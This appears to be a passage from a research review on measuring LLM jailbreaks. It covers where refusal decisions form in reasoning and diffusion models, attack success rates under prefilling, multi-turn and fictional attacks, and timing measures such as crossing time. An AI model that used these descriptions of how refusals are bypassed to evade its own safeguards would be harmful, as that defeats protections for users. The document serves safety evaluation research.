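| Trace only | 301 | 0.10 | None | 0 |
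| Answer only | 821 | 0.15 | 21 | 0.75 |
| Both | 301 | 0.25 | 21 | 0.75 |

Which count makes sense depends on who can read the trace. If a company hides the trace, users see only the answer, but someone who runs the model at home can read the trace too.

In *Beyond Safe Answers*, Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to judge the reasoning trace and the answer separately for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output). On StrongREJECT's harmful requests, 52.1% of replies were unsafe in both parts, 25.2% only in the trace and 1.3% only in the answer. The attack success rate is therefore 53.4% counting only unsafe answers and 78.6% counting replies with either part unsafe. Almost every unsafe answer followed an unsafe trace, so a pivot measured over the whole output would nearly always fall in the trace.

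The trace figures are less certain than the answer figures. Yun and colleagues compared six automatic judges with human labels, and all six were less accurate on traces than on answers, by 5 to 24 percentage points. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 85% of traces and 90% of answers. Traces often contain reasoning about a danger and how to respond to it, which may be hard to distinguish from planning to help. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels each sentence of a trace by its role in moving towards or away from harmful compliance, and such labels could help locate a pivot in the trace.

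### When the outcome settles

A harmful answer can be all but certain long before its first harmful token. Let q_t be the chance that the final answer refuses, given the prompt x and the first t tokens of output:

$$q_t = P(\text{final answer refuses} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

The decision point can then be defined as the earliest t from which q_t stays below 0.05 or stays above 0.95. When a model complies, its decision point could come ten tokens into its trace and its pivot, the first harmful token, 900 tokens later.

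In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025, revised 2026), Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, sampled five reasoning traces for each prompt, and sampled five answers from each trace. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when the trace was fixed. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a trace was 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1.

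They then took 32 prompts on which different traces led to different outcomes, cut the traces after each sentence, and let the model finish ten times from each cut. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one sentence was often enough to settle the outcome. In one case, two opening sentences restated the request in nearly the same words, but one led to an average compliance score of 0.98 and the other to 0.00. For GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually. Training may explain the difference, since OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety policies and the distilled model learned by imitation, but the models also differ in size.

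Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, place the decision even earlier. Probes trained on four models' internal activity at the first token of the reasoning trace predicted, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, whether the final answer would be a refusal. The token itself predicted almost nothing. The signal in the internal activity was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end.

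These results conflict less than they seem to. Activity at the first trace token depends only on the prompt and that token. If a model refuses a prompt in half of its samples but always starts its trace with the same word, that activity is identical in every sample, so the probe can't predict which samples will end in refusal. It can still score well overall by separating the prompts that the model nearly always refuses from those it nearly always answers. Ri and colleagues tested thousands of prompts of all kinds, while the sentence-by-sentence test used only prompts selected because the trace affected the outcome. Whether the model refuses is probably nearly settled before the trace begins for most requests, and settled within the trace for a minority.

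Longer reasoning seems to change few outcomes. When Ri and colleagues cut reasoning traces to a fifth of their length and sampled eight final answers from each, the answers mostly agreed. When they compared each model with reasoning on and off, 70% to 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome, and no model became both safer on harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found that turning reasoning on made three Qwen3 models somewhat less safe. For the largest, the rate of harmful answers rose from 30.9% to 41.5%.

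The trace still appears to influence whether the model refuses, rather than only recording a decision already made. Yang, Meier and colleagues altered the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to push it away from refusing. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original trace and 70% when they removed it. When the model wrote a new trace under the same push, 94% of refusals reversed, and the new trace preserved about half of that effect after the push ended.

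*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) instead locates the failure at the end of the reasoning trace. Its probe gives each token a refusal score. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the score stayed high through most of the trace and dropped sharply at the stock tokens that close it. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so a high score could mean only that the text concerns something dangerous. It might also reflect what the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe on a model answering multiple-choice questions mostly picked up the option the model was about to mention, even when its final choice was different. One of that experiment's controls failed, so the result is only suggestive. Still, a refusal score could fall for the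 same reason, as the model stops discussing the danger and starts to answer. Yin and colleagues have stronger evidence that the boundary matters. They switched off a small set of attention heads, which carry information between positions, and the attack success rate fell below 10% in poorly aligned models.

### A drop at the first reasoning token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied some of the same distilled models but found a drop at the start of the trace. They compared each reasoning model with an ordinary instruction-tuned model from the same family. In the ordinary model, they identified attention heads that support refusal, switched them off, and used the resulting change in activity to find a refusal direction for each of the model's L layers. With d₁, …, d_L as these directions and a₁, …, a_L as a model's activity in each layer at a given token, the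 token's score is the average of how far the activity points along the directions:

$$\text{refusal score} = \frac{d_1 \cdot a_1 + d_2 \cdot a_2 + \dots + d_L \cdot a_L}{L}$$

Ordinary and reasoning models had partly similar scores while processing a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, the ordinary model's score stayed high and the reasoning model's fell. To compare pairs of models, the researchers divided the amount the gap widened at that token by the average size of the scores around it. The result was 189% for the distilled Llama 8B model, 100% for a 14B Qwen model and only 20% for a 7B one.

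To test whether the drop matters, they intervened at that token, either forcing the trace to open with a short phrase about safety or adding the refusal direction to the model's activations. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT.

| Change at the start of the trace | Distilled Qwen 7B | Distilled Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| One word about safety | 20.1% | 4.5% |
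| Five-token phrase | 15.7% | 7.4% |
| Eight-token phrase | 24.6% | 10.5% |
| Refusal direction added | 15.0% | 7.4% |

One word did about as well as eight. But a word about safety also gives the model a subject to continue with, so it may not work by reversing the drop. An unrelated word would have been a useful control. Adding the refusal direction is better evidence because it does not change the text, but it shows only that a push towards refusal works at this point, not what caused the original failures.

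The position of the intervention mattered. The researchers trained a special token, made of adjustable numbers instead of a word, to make the model safer. Placed at the end of the prompt, it cut the attack success rate to 4.8% for the Qwen model and 2.2% for the Llama model. With a token trained the same way for the beginning of the prompt, the rates were 64.9% and 41.9%, higher than with no token. The token at the end also raised false refusals on XSTest, from 13.2% to 37.2% for the Qwen model and from 5.2% to 11.6% for the Llama model.

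There are good reasons to doubt that the drop is a safety failure. *First Token Matters* cautions that the Llama model, which shows the largest effect on harmful requests, also shows a noticeable drop on harmless ones. The Qwen model stays fairly stable on harmless requests, but its effect on harmful ones is small, and it is the less safe of the two. The models also usually start with a word such as "Okay" even when they go on to refuse. Much of the drop may therefore come from the stock way these models begin to reason. The start of the trace looks like a good place to intervene, but a low refusal score there doesn't mean the model has decided to comply.

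### An assessment before the reply

In *ShallowDefend* (October 2026), the model writes a line assessing the user's intent, states its decision in a label such as "refuse" or "comply", and then writes the reply. The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model if a reply follows its label in the last turn and the label matches what the researchers already know about the conversation.

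Across five sets of such attacks, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Asking the untrained models to use the format raised the averages only to 66.3% and 71.8%. Training also increased false refusals on XSTest, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

The KL curve can't directly show what happens during an assessment, because the researchers measured it on replies by the original model, which contain no assessment and no label. They marked the label's position from other replies that the models wrote themselves. The curve therefore shows how the trained and untrained models differ when given a direct answer that leaves out the format they were told to use. This limits what its shape can reveal about deeper training, even though it stays high well past the opening tokens and peaks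 near the label.

The paper's interventions are more informative because they show that training changed more than the choice of label. When the researchers replaced the assessment and label with a fixed version ending in "refuse", even the untrained models gave only safe replies. When the fixed version ended in "comply", the untrained models became much less safe, while the trained ones remained far safer.

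The researchers also forced the label "refuse" and then supplied the first k tokens of a harmful reply. A few tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model lost its protection gradually, but the trained Qwen model was hardly better than the untrained one at larger values of k. *ShallowDefend* calls the defence "shallow by construction".

This looks mainly like an early decision moved elsewhere, with some added depth in one of the two models. The move can still be worthwhile, because a model that assesses the conversation before committing can use more information than one that has to refuse with its first word. But removing the label from training did more damage than removing the assessment, so the commitment seems to provide most of the protection.

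### Filling in a reply in any order

All these models write tokens in the order they appear in the text. Diffusion language models can write them in a different order. They start with a reply made entirely of masks, which are placeholders for missing tokens. At each step, the model predicts a token for every masked position, and the software keeps some of those predictions and leaves the other positions masked. For "I cannot help with that", it might keep "cannot" and "help" first, then "I" and "that", and finally "with". Developers train the model to restore tokens they have masked at random.

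Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, repeated the KL comparison for LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. They used 150 harmful prompts with answers from the base model, and revealed each answer from left to right, in order of the model's confidence, or at random. In all three orders, the aligned and base models differed strongly in the earliest steps and much less later. Early steps in the random order are scattered across the text, so token position can't explain the pattern. However, the early predictions are based on less text, and other kinds of training might produce a similar peak for that reason.

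*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, September 2026) tested the effect on safety directly, using base and aligned versions of LLaDA and of Dream, a 7B diffusion model. Before the first step, the researchers fixed either a refusal or a phrase agreeing to help at one of five positions in a 128-token reply. The model then filled in the rest. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT, with approximate positions.

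| Model and fixed phrase | No phrase | Token 1 | Token 16 | Token 32 | Token 64 | Token 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned LLaDA, agreement | 1.3% | 93.9% | 71.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Aligned Dream, agreement | 1.9% | 74.1% | 31.6% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Base LLaDA, refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 16.6% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Base Dream, refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 24.6% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

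Wang, Shi and colleagues conclude that early commitments affect safety wherever they appear, and that early positions strengthen the effect. LLaDA fits this well, since a phrase three-quarters of the way through the reply still raised the aligned model's rate from about 1% to 30%. Position mattered much more for Dream, where a phrase in the second half had little effect.

Some of the position effect may come from how much room the phrase leaves in the reply. An agreement at token 96 leaves only about 30 tokens after it for harmful content, while a refusal there leaves 95 tokens before it in which a base model can answer. Moving the phrase therefore also changes how much of the reply it can easily influence.

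The study also varied the step at which the software fixed a refusal word, which it did only if that word was the model's top prediction at any masked position. In the base models, fixing the word very early lowered the attack success rate, but the benefit faded after about step 8. Because the software acted only when a refusal word was already the top prediction, it may have changed fewer replies at later steps. A cleaner test would fix the same phrase at the same position in every reply and vary only the step.

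In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) report the opposite effect of position. With LLaDA, fixing a phrase in the middle of the reply did more harm than fixing one at the start. But they used phrases of agreement at the start and phrases from a set of instructions in the middle, so the wording changed along with the position. They also found that LLaDA by default fills in text roughly from left to right. In ordinary use, therefore, where text appears in the reply is still closely linked to when it is generated, even in this diffusion model.

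These models may also take several steps to decide whether to refuse, and can favour a refusal for a while before complying. Wang, Shi and colleagues found that a refusal word was at some point the top prediction near the start of 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies and 96% of Dream's, but the software fixed such a word in place in only 4.1% and 2.0% of them. In LLaDA's safe replies, the refusal signal lasted an average of 21 steps before the software fixed a token, compared with 7 in unsafe ones.

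Diffusion models can also learn to stop after a harmful answer has begun. Jeung and colleagues masked random tokens in harmful answers and trained the model to predict an end-of-text token at every masked position, much as Yuan and colleagues had trained left-to-right models to predict "sorry" at every position. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 69.6% to 1.9% on LLaDA and from 64.0% to zero on Dream.

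### Position in the text or moment of decision

The evidence suggests that the early-token pattern depends more on when the model's decision is made than on where tokens appear in the reply, though position may still matter. In reasoning models, the outcome is often settled before the first token of the answer is written. In LLaDA, the differences between aligned and base models are concentrated in the early steps, even when those steps fill random places in the text. In ordinary models, inserting the assistant header hundreds of tokens into a harmful reply can bring refusals back, which also supports this interpretation.

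Position probably matters because the opening of a text constrains so much of what follows. Dream's results suggest that this effect can be strong even when the model is free to fill in the end first. When a model writes from left to right and answers at once, the opening is both the earliest text and the first chance to decide how to respond. Measurements on such a model alone therefore can't distinguish whether safety training has changed the model's behavior at the start of the text or at its first chance to decide.

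## Whether timing tells us more than the success rate

Finding where harm begins takes far more work than counting harmful replies, so it is worth doing only if we learn something from it that we can't learn from the attack success rate. A useful measure of timing would distinguish between failures that count equally toward the success rate, and would help predict how a model behaves under a new attack or after further training. It should also stay about the same when only the judge, reply length or prompt format changes.

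The ASR itself can vary widely with the scoring method. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the replies in three ways. For an attack that translates the request into a less common language, the ASR was 96.0% when they searched for refusal phrases, 62.7% when they used a trained classifier, and 2.7% when a language model graded the replies using StrongREJECT's instructions. The attack ranked first of the eight by the first two methods and last by the third. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The phrase search counted those 31 as successes because they contained no refusal phrase.

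Using the same judge throughout doesn't remove the problem. *HarmBench* lists comparability among its requirements for tests of this kind, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two equally vulnerable systems get average ASRs of 46% and 60% because the judge makes different errors on each system's replies.

*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) ranked attacks by attack success rate (ASR) and by how much a model's safety improved after training on them. The two rankings matched only weakly, which leaves room for a measure that better predicts the improvement.

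### Tracking refusal words during a reply

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, carried out the most direct test of timing so far. Their method, Temporal Logit Observability (TLO), looks at the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, before it converts them into probabilities. It uses two fixed lists of English phrases. One has 26 entries associated with refusing, such as "I cannot" and "illegal", and the other has 21 associated with complying, such as "certainly" and "tutorial". At each step t, the method averages the ten highest scores among each list's tokens and subtracts one average from the other:

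$$S_t = \mu_{\text{comply}}(t) - \mu_{\text{refuse}}(t)$$

This is the compliance-refusal margin. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, had used a similar gap at the first token to measure how much room a model's refusals have. The crossing time is the first step at which the refusal words score higher:

$$t_{\text{cross}} = \min\{t \ge 1 : S_t < 0\}$$

If the margins for the first four tokens are 3.0, 1.2, −0.4 and −2.1, the crossing time is 3. Crossing time marks the first sign of refusal, unlike the pivot position, which marks the first harmful content. A late crossing should therefore be a bad sign.

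The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with three types of attack. One is spread over several turns, one adds an optimised string to the request, and one wraps the request in fiction. They used 60 harmful requests for each of the 12 combinations of model and attack, which produced 720 replies, and used Llama Guard 3 to classify which attacks succeeded. For comparison, they also put 60 harmless requests into each attack's format.

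Raw margins from different models aren't comparable, so Park and colleagues place each condition's successful attacks on a scale between two reference points:

$$\text{RP} = \frac{M_{\text{success}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}{M_{\text{benign}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}$$

Here M is the average margin over the successful attacks, all the harmful requests, or the harmless requests in the same format. A value of 0 means the successful attacks look like harmful requests in general, and 1 means they look like harmless ones. The researchers calculate this value once for the margin just before the reply starts and once for the average margin during the reply, which gives each condition two coordinates.

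The fictional attack had nearly the same success rate on Llama (55.0%) and Qwen (58.3%), but its coordinates were 0.35 and 0.84 on Llama and 0.14 and 0.31 on Qwen. Once the reply was under way, Llama's replies to successful attacks looked much more like answers to harmless requests than Qwen's did.

The distance between the two points is 0.57, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 1.03. It means little that the interval excludes zero, because a distance can't be negative and random error alone will separate two estimated points. The coordinates also measure the size and direction of the margin at two stages, not when it changes. Still, they pick up a difference between two conditions that can't be distinguished by ASR.

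### Predicting which attacks succeed

Crossing time separated failed attacks from successful ones with an AUC of 0.784. The average margin over the first five tokens did almost as well, at 0.771, so much of the information about whether an attack succeeds is available by then. This fits the other evidence that the opening of the reply matters a great deal.

But these figures pool all 12 conditions, which can make a measure look better than it is. On Mistral, the multi-turn attack succeeded on 3 of 60 requests and the fictional attack on 48 of 60. A measure could give every reply to the fictional attack the same high value and every reply to the multi-turn attack the same low value. Its pooled AUC for these 120 replies would be 0.88, even though it couldn't distinguish successes from failures within either attack.

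Park and colleagues also report results for each condition separately, which avoids this problem.

| Measure | AUC, all replies pooled | AUC, average of the 12 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing time | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.748 | 0.702 |
| Average margin, first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Average margin, whole reply | 0.758 | 0.750 |

Within a condition, crossing time did slightly worse than a plain search for refusal phrases. The average margin over the whole reply did best, but it isn't a measure of timing. The main advantage of crossing time is probably practical, since software can use it to stop a reply that has just begun.

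The researchers tried this with a simple rule. If the refusal words have not outscored the compliance words by the fifth token, the software stops the reply and substitutes a standard refusal. Overall ASR fell from 39.6% to 13.1%, but the effect depended heavily on the attack. The figures below combine the four models.

| Attack | ASR without the rule | ASR with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | 57.9% | 3.3% |
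| Optimised string | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Multi-turn | 17.1% | 17.1% |

The rule stopped none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks on the four models. In each reply, the refusal words must therefore have come out ahead within five tokens, and the model complied anyway.

The rule may not be picking out harmful replies, even where it lowers the attack success rate. For the optimised string on Qwen, it cut that rate from 76.7% to 8.3%, but crossing time separated harmful replies from harmless ones little better than chance (AUC 0.519). The rule probably stopped most replies in that condition, whether they were harmful or not.

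The results for harmless requests also indicate that the rule responds largely to the format of the prompt. It stopped none of the replies to ordinary harmless requests, but 46.0% of those to harmless requests in an attack's format. A stricter version, which also considers the margin before the reply starts, lowered that figure to 12.6%, but it reduced the ASR by only 17.1 percentage points, compared with 26.5 for the original rule.

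### What the margin measures

The rule stops every reply in which the refusal words have not come out ahead by the fifth token. If the researchers applied the same rule to the ordinary harmless requests, the lack of false alarms means that the refusal words came out ahead by then in all of those replies too, which is odd because the model was about to give ordinary help.

A negative margin may often reflect ordinary wording, because the method splits each phrase in its word lists into tokens and ignores their order. The "I" in "I cannot" therefore counts as a refusal word wherever it is likely to come next. The method also tracks words associated with refusing and complying, not harmful content itself, so it can give the wrong result when a model complies without using the listed words or apologises before complying.

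Park and colleagues checked whether the exact lists mattered. On a small set of Llama replies, five versions of the lists gave AUCs between 0.964 and 0.989 for the average margin, though few of the attacks that produced those replies had succeeded. They also compared the margin with a refusal direction in each model's internal activity. The two moved together as expected in 10 of the 12 conditions, and both exceptions were on Qwen.

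Even if the margin agreed perfectly with the refusal direction, that wouldn't show that it can predict robustness. *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety* reports that a model's alignment with refusal directions did not predict how well it withstood short pieces of text inserted partway through a reply.

Park and colleagues deliberately built another limitation into the two-coordinate scale. The "all harmful requests" reference includes the successful attacks, so a higher ASR moves the reference closer to those attacks. The ratio's numerator therefore equals the difference in margin between successful and failed attacks, multiplied by 1 − ASR.

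If successful and failed attacks differ by the same amount in two conditions, the coordinates keep 95% of that difference at an ASR of 5% but only 20% at an ASR of 80%. A value near zero at a high ASR could therefore mean that successful and failed attacks look alike, or only that the high ASR has shrunk the difference between them. Park and colleagues describe the coordinates as a complement to the ASR that is most informative when the ASR is in the middle range.

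The results held up reasonably well with other judges. The AUC for crossing time was 0.734 when HarmBench's classifier judged the replies and 0.804 when GPT-4o did. The researchers also labelled each condition by whether the main shift came before the reply, during it, or not reliably at either stage. Only 11 of these labels could be reassigned using GPT-4o's judgments, and 3 of them changed, so conclusions about individual conditions are less secure than the overall result.

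All four models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the replies were only about 64 tokens long. The study could not have detected harmful content that would have started later, such as at token 100. This matters for studying the pivot because the Kelp figures suggest that harmful replies often begin harmlessly.

The study also doesn't test whether timing predicts the effect of new attacks or of further training. A side experiment gives some reason for caution, because it shows that a measure can work very well on the attacks used to develop it but much less well on others. The researchers made new word lists from the replies, choosing words that were much more common in successful attacks than in other replies. These lists identified successful attacks with an AUC of about 0.93 on the kind of data they came from, but only about 0.65 on other attacks or models.

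### Padding a reply with harmless text

Pivot position and payload share can distinguish between replies that the ASR scores the same. This is useful only if the differences reflect something about safety, since a count of commas could also distinguish the replies.

Suppose a model answers a harmful request in 200 tokens, and tokens 21 to 120 are harmful. Its developer changes the system prompt so that every answer includes 200 tokens of general background, at either the beginning or the end. The model's weights and the harmful passage stay the same.

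| Reply | Pivot position | Relative pivot | Harmful payload share | Harmful tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Background at the beginning | 221 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 100 |
| Background at the end | 21 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 100 |

The background changes both measures for reasons unrelated to safety training. At the beginning, it makes the model look safer on both. At the end, it makes the model look worse on the relative pivot but better on the share.

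Harmless questions could help correct the pivot for the effect of the new format. If the model's answers to harmless how-to questions reach their first useful step at token 15 in the original format and token 215 when the background comes first, the harmful answer starts 6 tokens later than the harmless ones in both formats. This correction requires harmless questions that call for a similar kind of answer. Even then, a 6-token delay is too short to mean much when judges can only locate the pivot to within about a sentence.

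Padding can also change the ASR, although it shouldn't. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) added harmless text to the end of replies without altering the harmful part. As the added text got longer, the share of harmful replies that HarmBench's judge missed rose from 12% to 94%. A better judge could avoid this error, but padding would change the payload share even with a perfect judge, because the payload share is defined using the reply's length.

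The choice of judge also affects which replies a researcher searches for a pivot, because only harmful replies have one. In the translation experiment, the phrase search counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes, and the judge following StrongREJECT's instructions counted 4. A researcher would therefore search either 144 replies or 4, and judges could still disagree about where the harm begins in them.

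### Grading the harm

A graded score can capture partial compliance without depending on how much of the reply is harmful. In StrongREJECT, a judge decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With r equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c as the two ratings, the score is

$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

A long, vague answer rated 2 and 2 scores 0.25, while a short, precise passage rated 5 and 5 scores 1, even if harmless text surrounds it. Scoring this way could reverse how the two 400-token replies compared earlier rank by payload share.

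JADES, a newer method, measures how much of the request the reply fulfils. It divides the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a reply fully answers the first sub-question, half answers the second and doesn't address the third. The reply scores 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. Padding shouldn't affect this score, because the weights depend only on the request.

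*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods with human labels. On 400 replies, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and StrongREJECT 89.5%. JADES also did best on a second dataset, which is reassuring because the first came from the paper that introduced JADES. But the main comparison treats partial and full success as the same, so it doesn't show how well the scores rank partial answers.

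*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found no sign that its graded judge gives longer replies safer scores. A padded refusal got the same score as a plain one, and in one group of replies the longer ones scored slightly worse (correlation 0.208). The padding test used a refusal, which is an easier case than padded harmful content.

StrongREJECT can mis-score replies that refuse and then comply, because any reply the judge labels a refusal scores 0, even if harmful content follows. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Style Over Substance* that better instructions can largely prevent this kind of mistake. Adding a refusal sentence before otherwise unchanged harmful text flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts with a general grading prompt, but only 1.7% with a prompt modelled on StrongREJECT that told it to grade only the usable content.

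*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats a refusal as only one piece of evidence. It scores separately whether the reply makes the harmful aim seem legitimate and whether it helps someone carry it out, so a reply that condemns the aim but supplies the method can score badly for the help it gives.

### Whether any of this predicts robustness

No published study seems to have tested whether pivot position, payload share, partial compliance or graded harm predicts how well a model will withstand a new attack or further training. The graded methods have better support as measures of how harmful a reply is, but that doesn't show that they predict how the model will behave later.

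Related work uses similar terms for other things. In *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, safety depth is a training target, the chosen position at which the model should learn to refuse, rather than a way of diagnosing an existing model. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures how many steps an attack takes before an AI agent first complies, and *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) counts the conversation turns before a model first gives a wrong answer.

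Those two papers do use a method that could improve on the average pivot. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, also takes account of cases in which the event never happens. For pivots, the central quantity would be the hazard, the chance that harm starts at token t in a reply that has reached that token without any:

$$h(t) = P(\text{harm starts at } t \mid \text{the reply reaches } t \text{ without harm})$$

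In the earlier example of 100 harmful replies, training turned 89 of the 90 immediate answers into refusals and didn't change the 10 replies that turn harmful at token 100, yet the mean pivot made the training look much deeper. The hazard correctly shows that training changed only the start. If the refusals are 40 tokens long, the hazard at token 1 falls from 0.90 to 0.01, but the hazard at token 100 is 1 both before and after training, because all 10 replies that get that far turn harmful.

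Padding would still shift the hazard to later tokens, so researchers would still need the correction from harmless questions. They would also have to treat a completed refusal as a separate outcome, because it can't turn harmful later. This differs from a medical study, where a patient who leaves may still die afterward.

Testing the pivot properly would require a group of models with similar ASRs under one attack. Researchers would record each model's corrected pivots, payload shares and graded scores. They would then measure each model's ASR again with supplied openings of increasing length, under a new type of attack, and after a fixed amount of harmless fine-tuning. If the pivot is a good measure of depth, adding it to the original ASR should better predict these later ASRs for models left out of the analysis.

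The FAR.AI study tested 50 open-weight models, so a comparison large enough to be useful looks feasible. The comparison should also include reply length and a plain search for refusal phrases as alternative predictors, since the phrase search did slightly better than crossing time within the TLO conditions.
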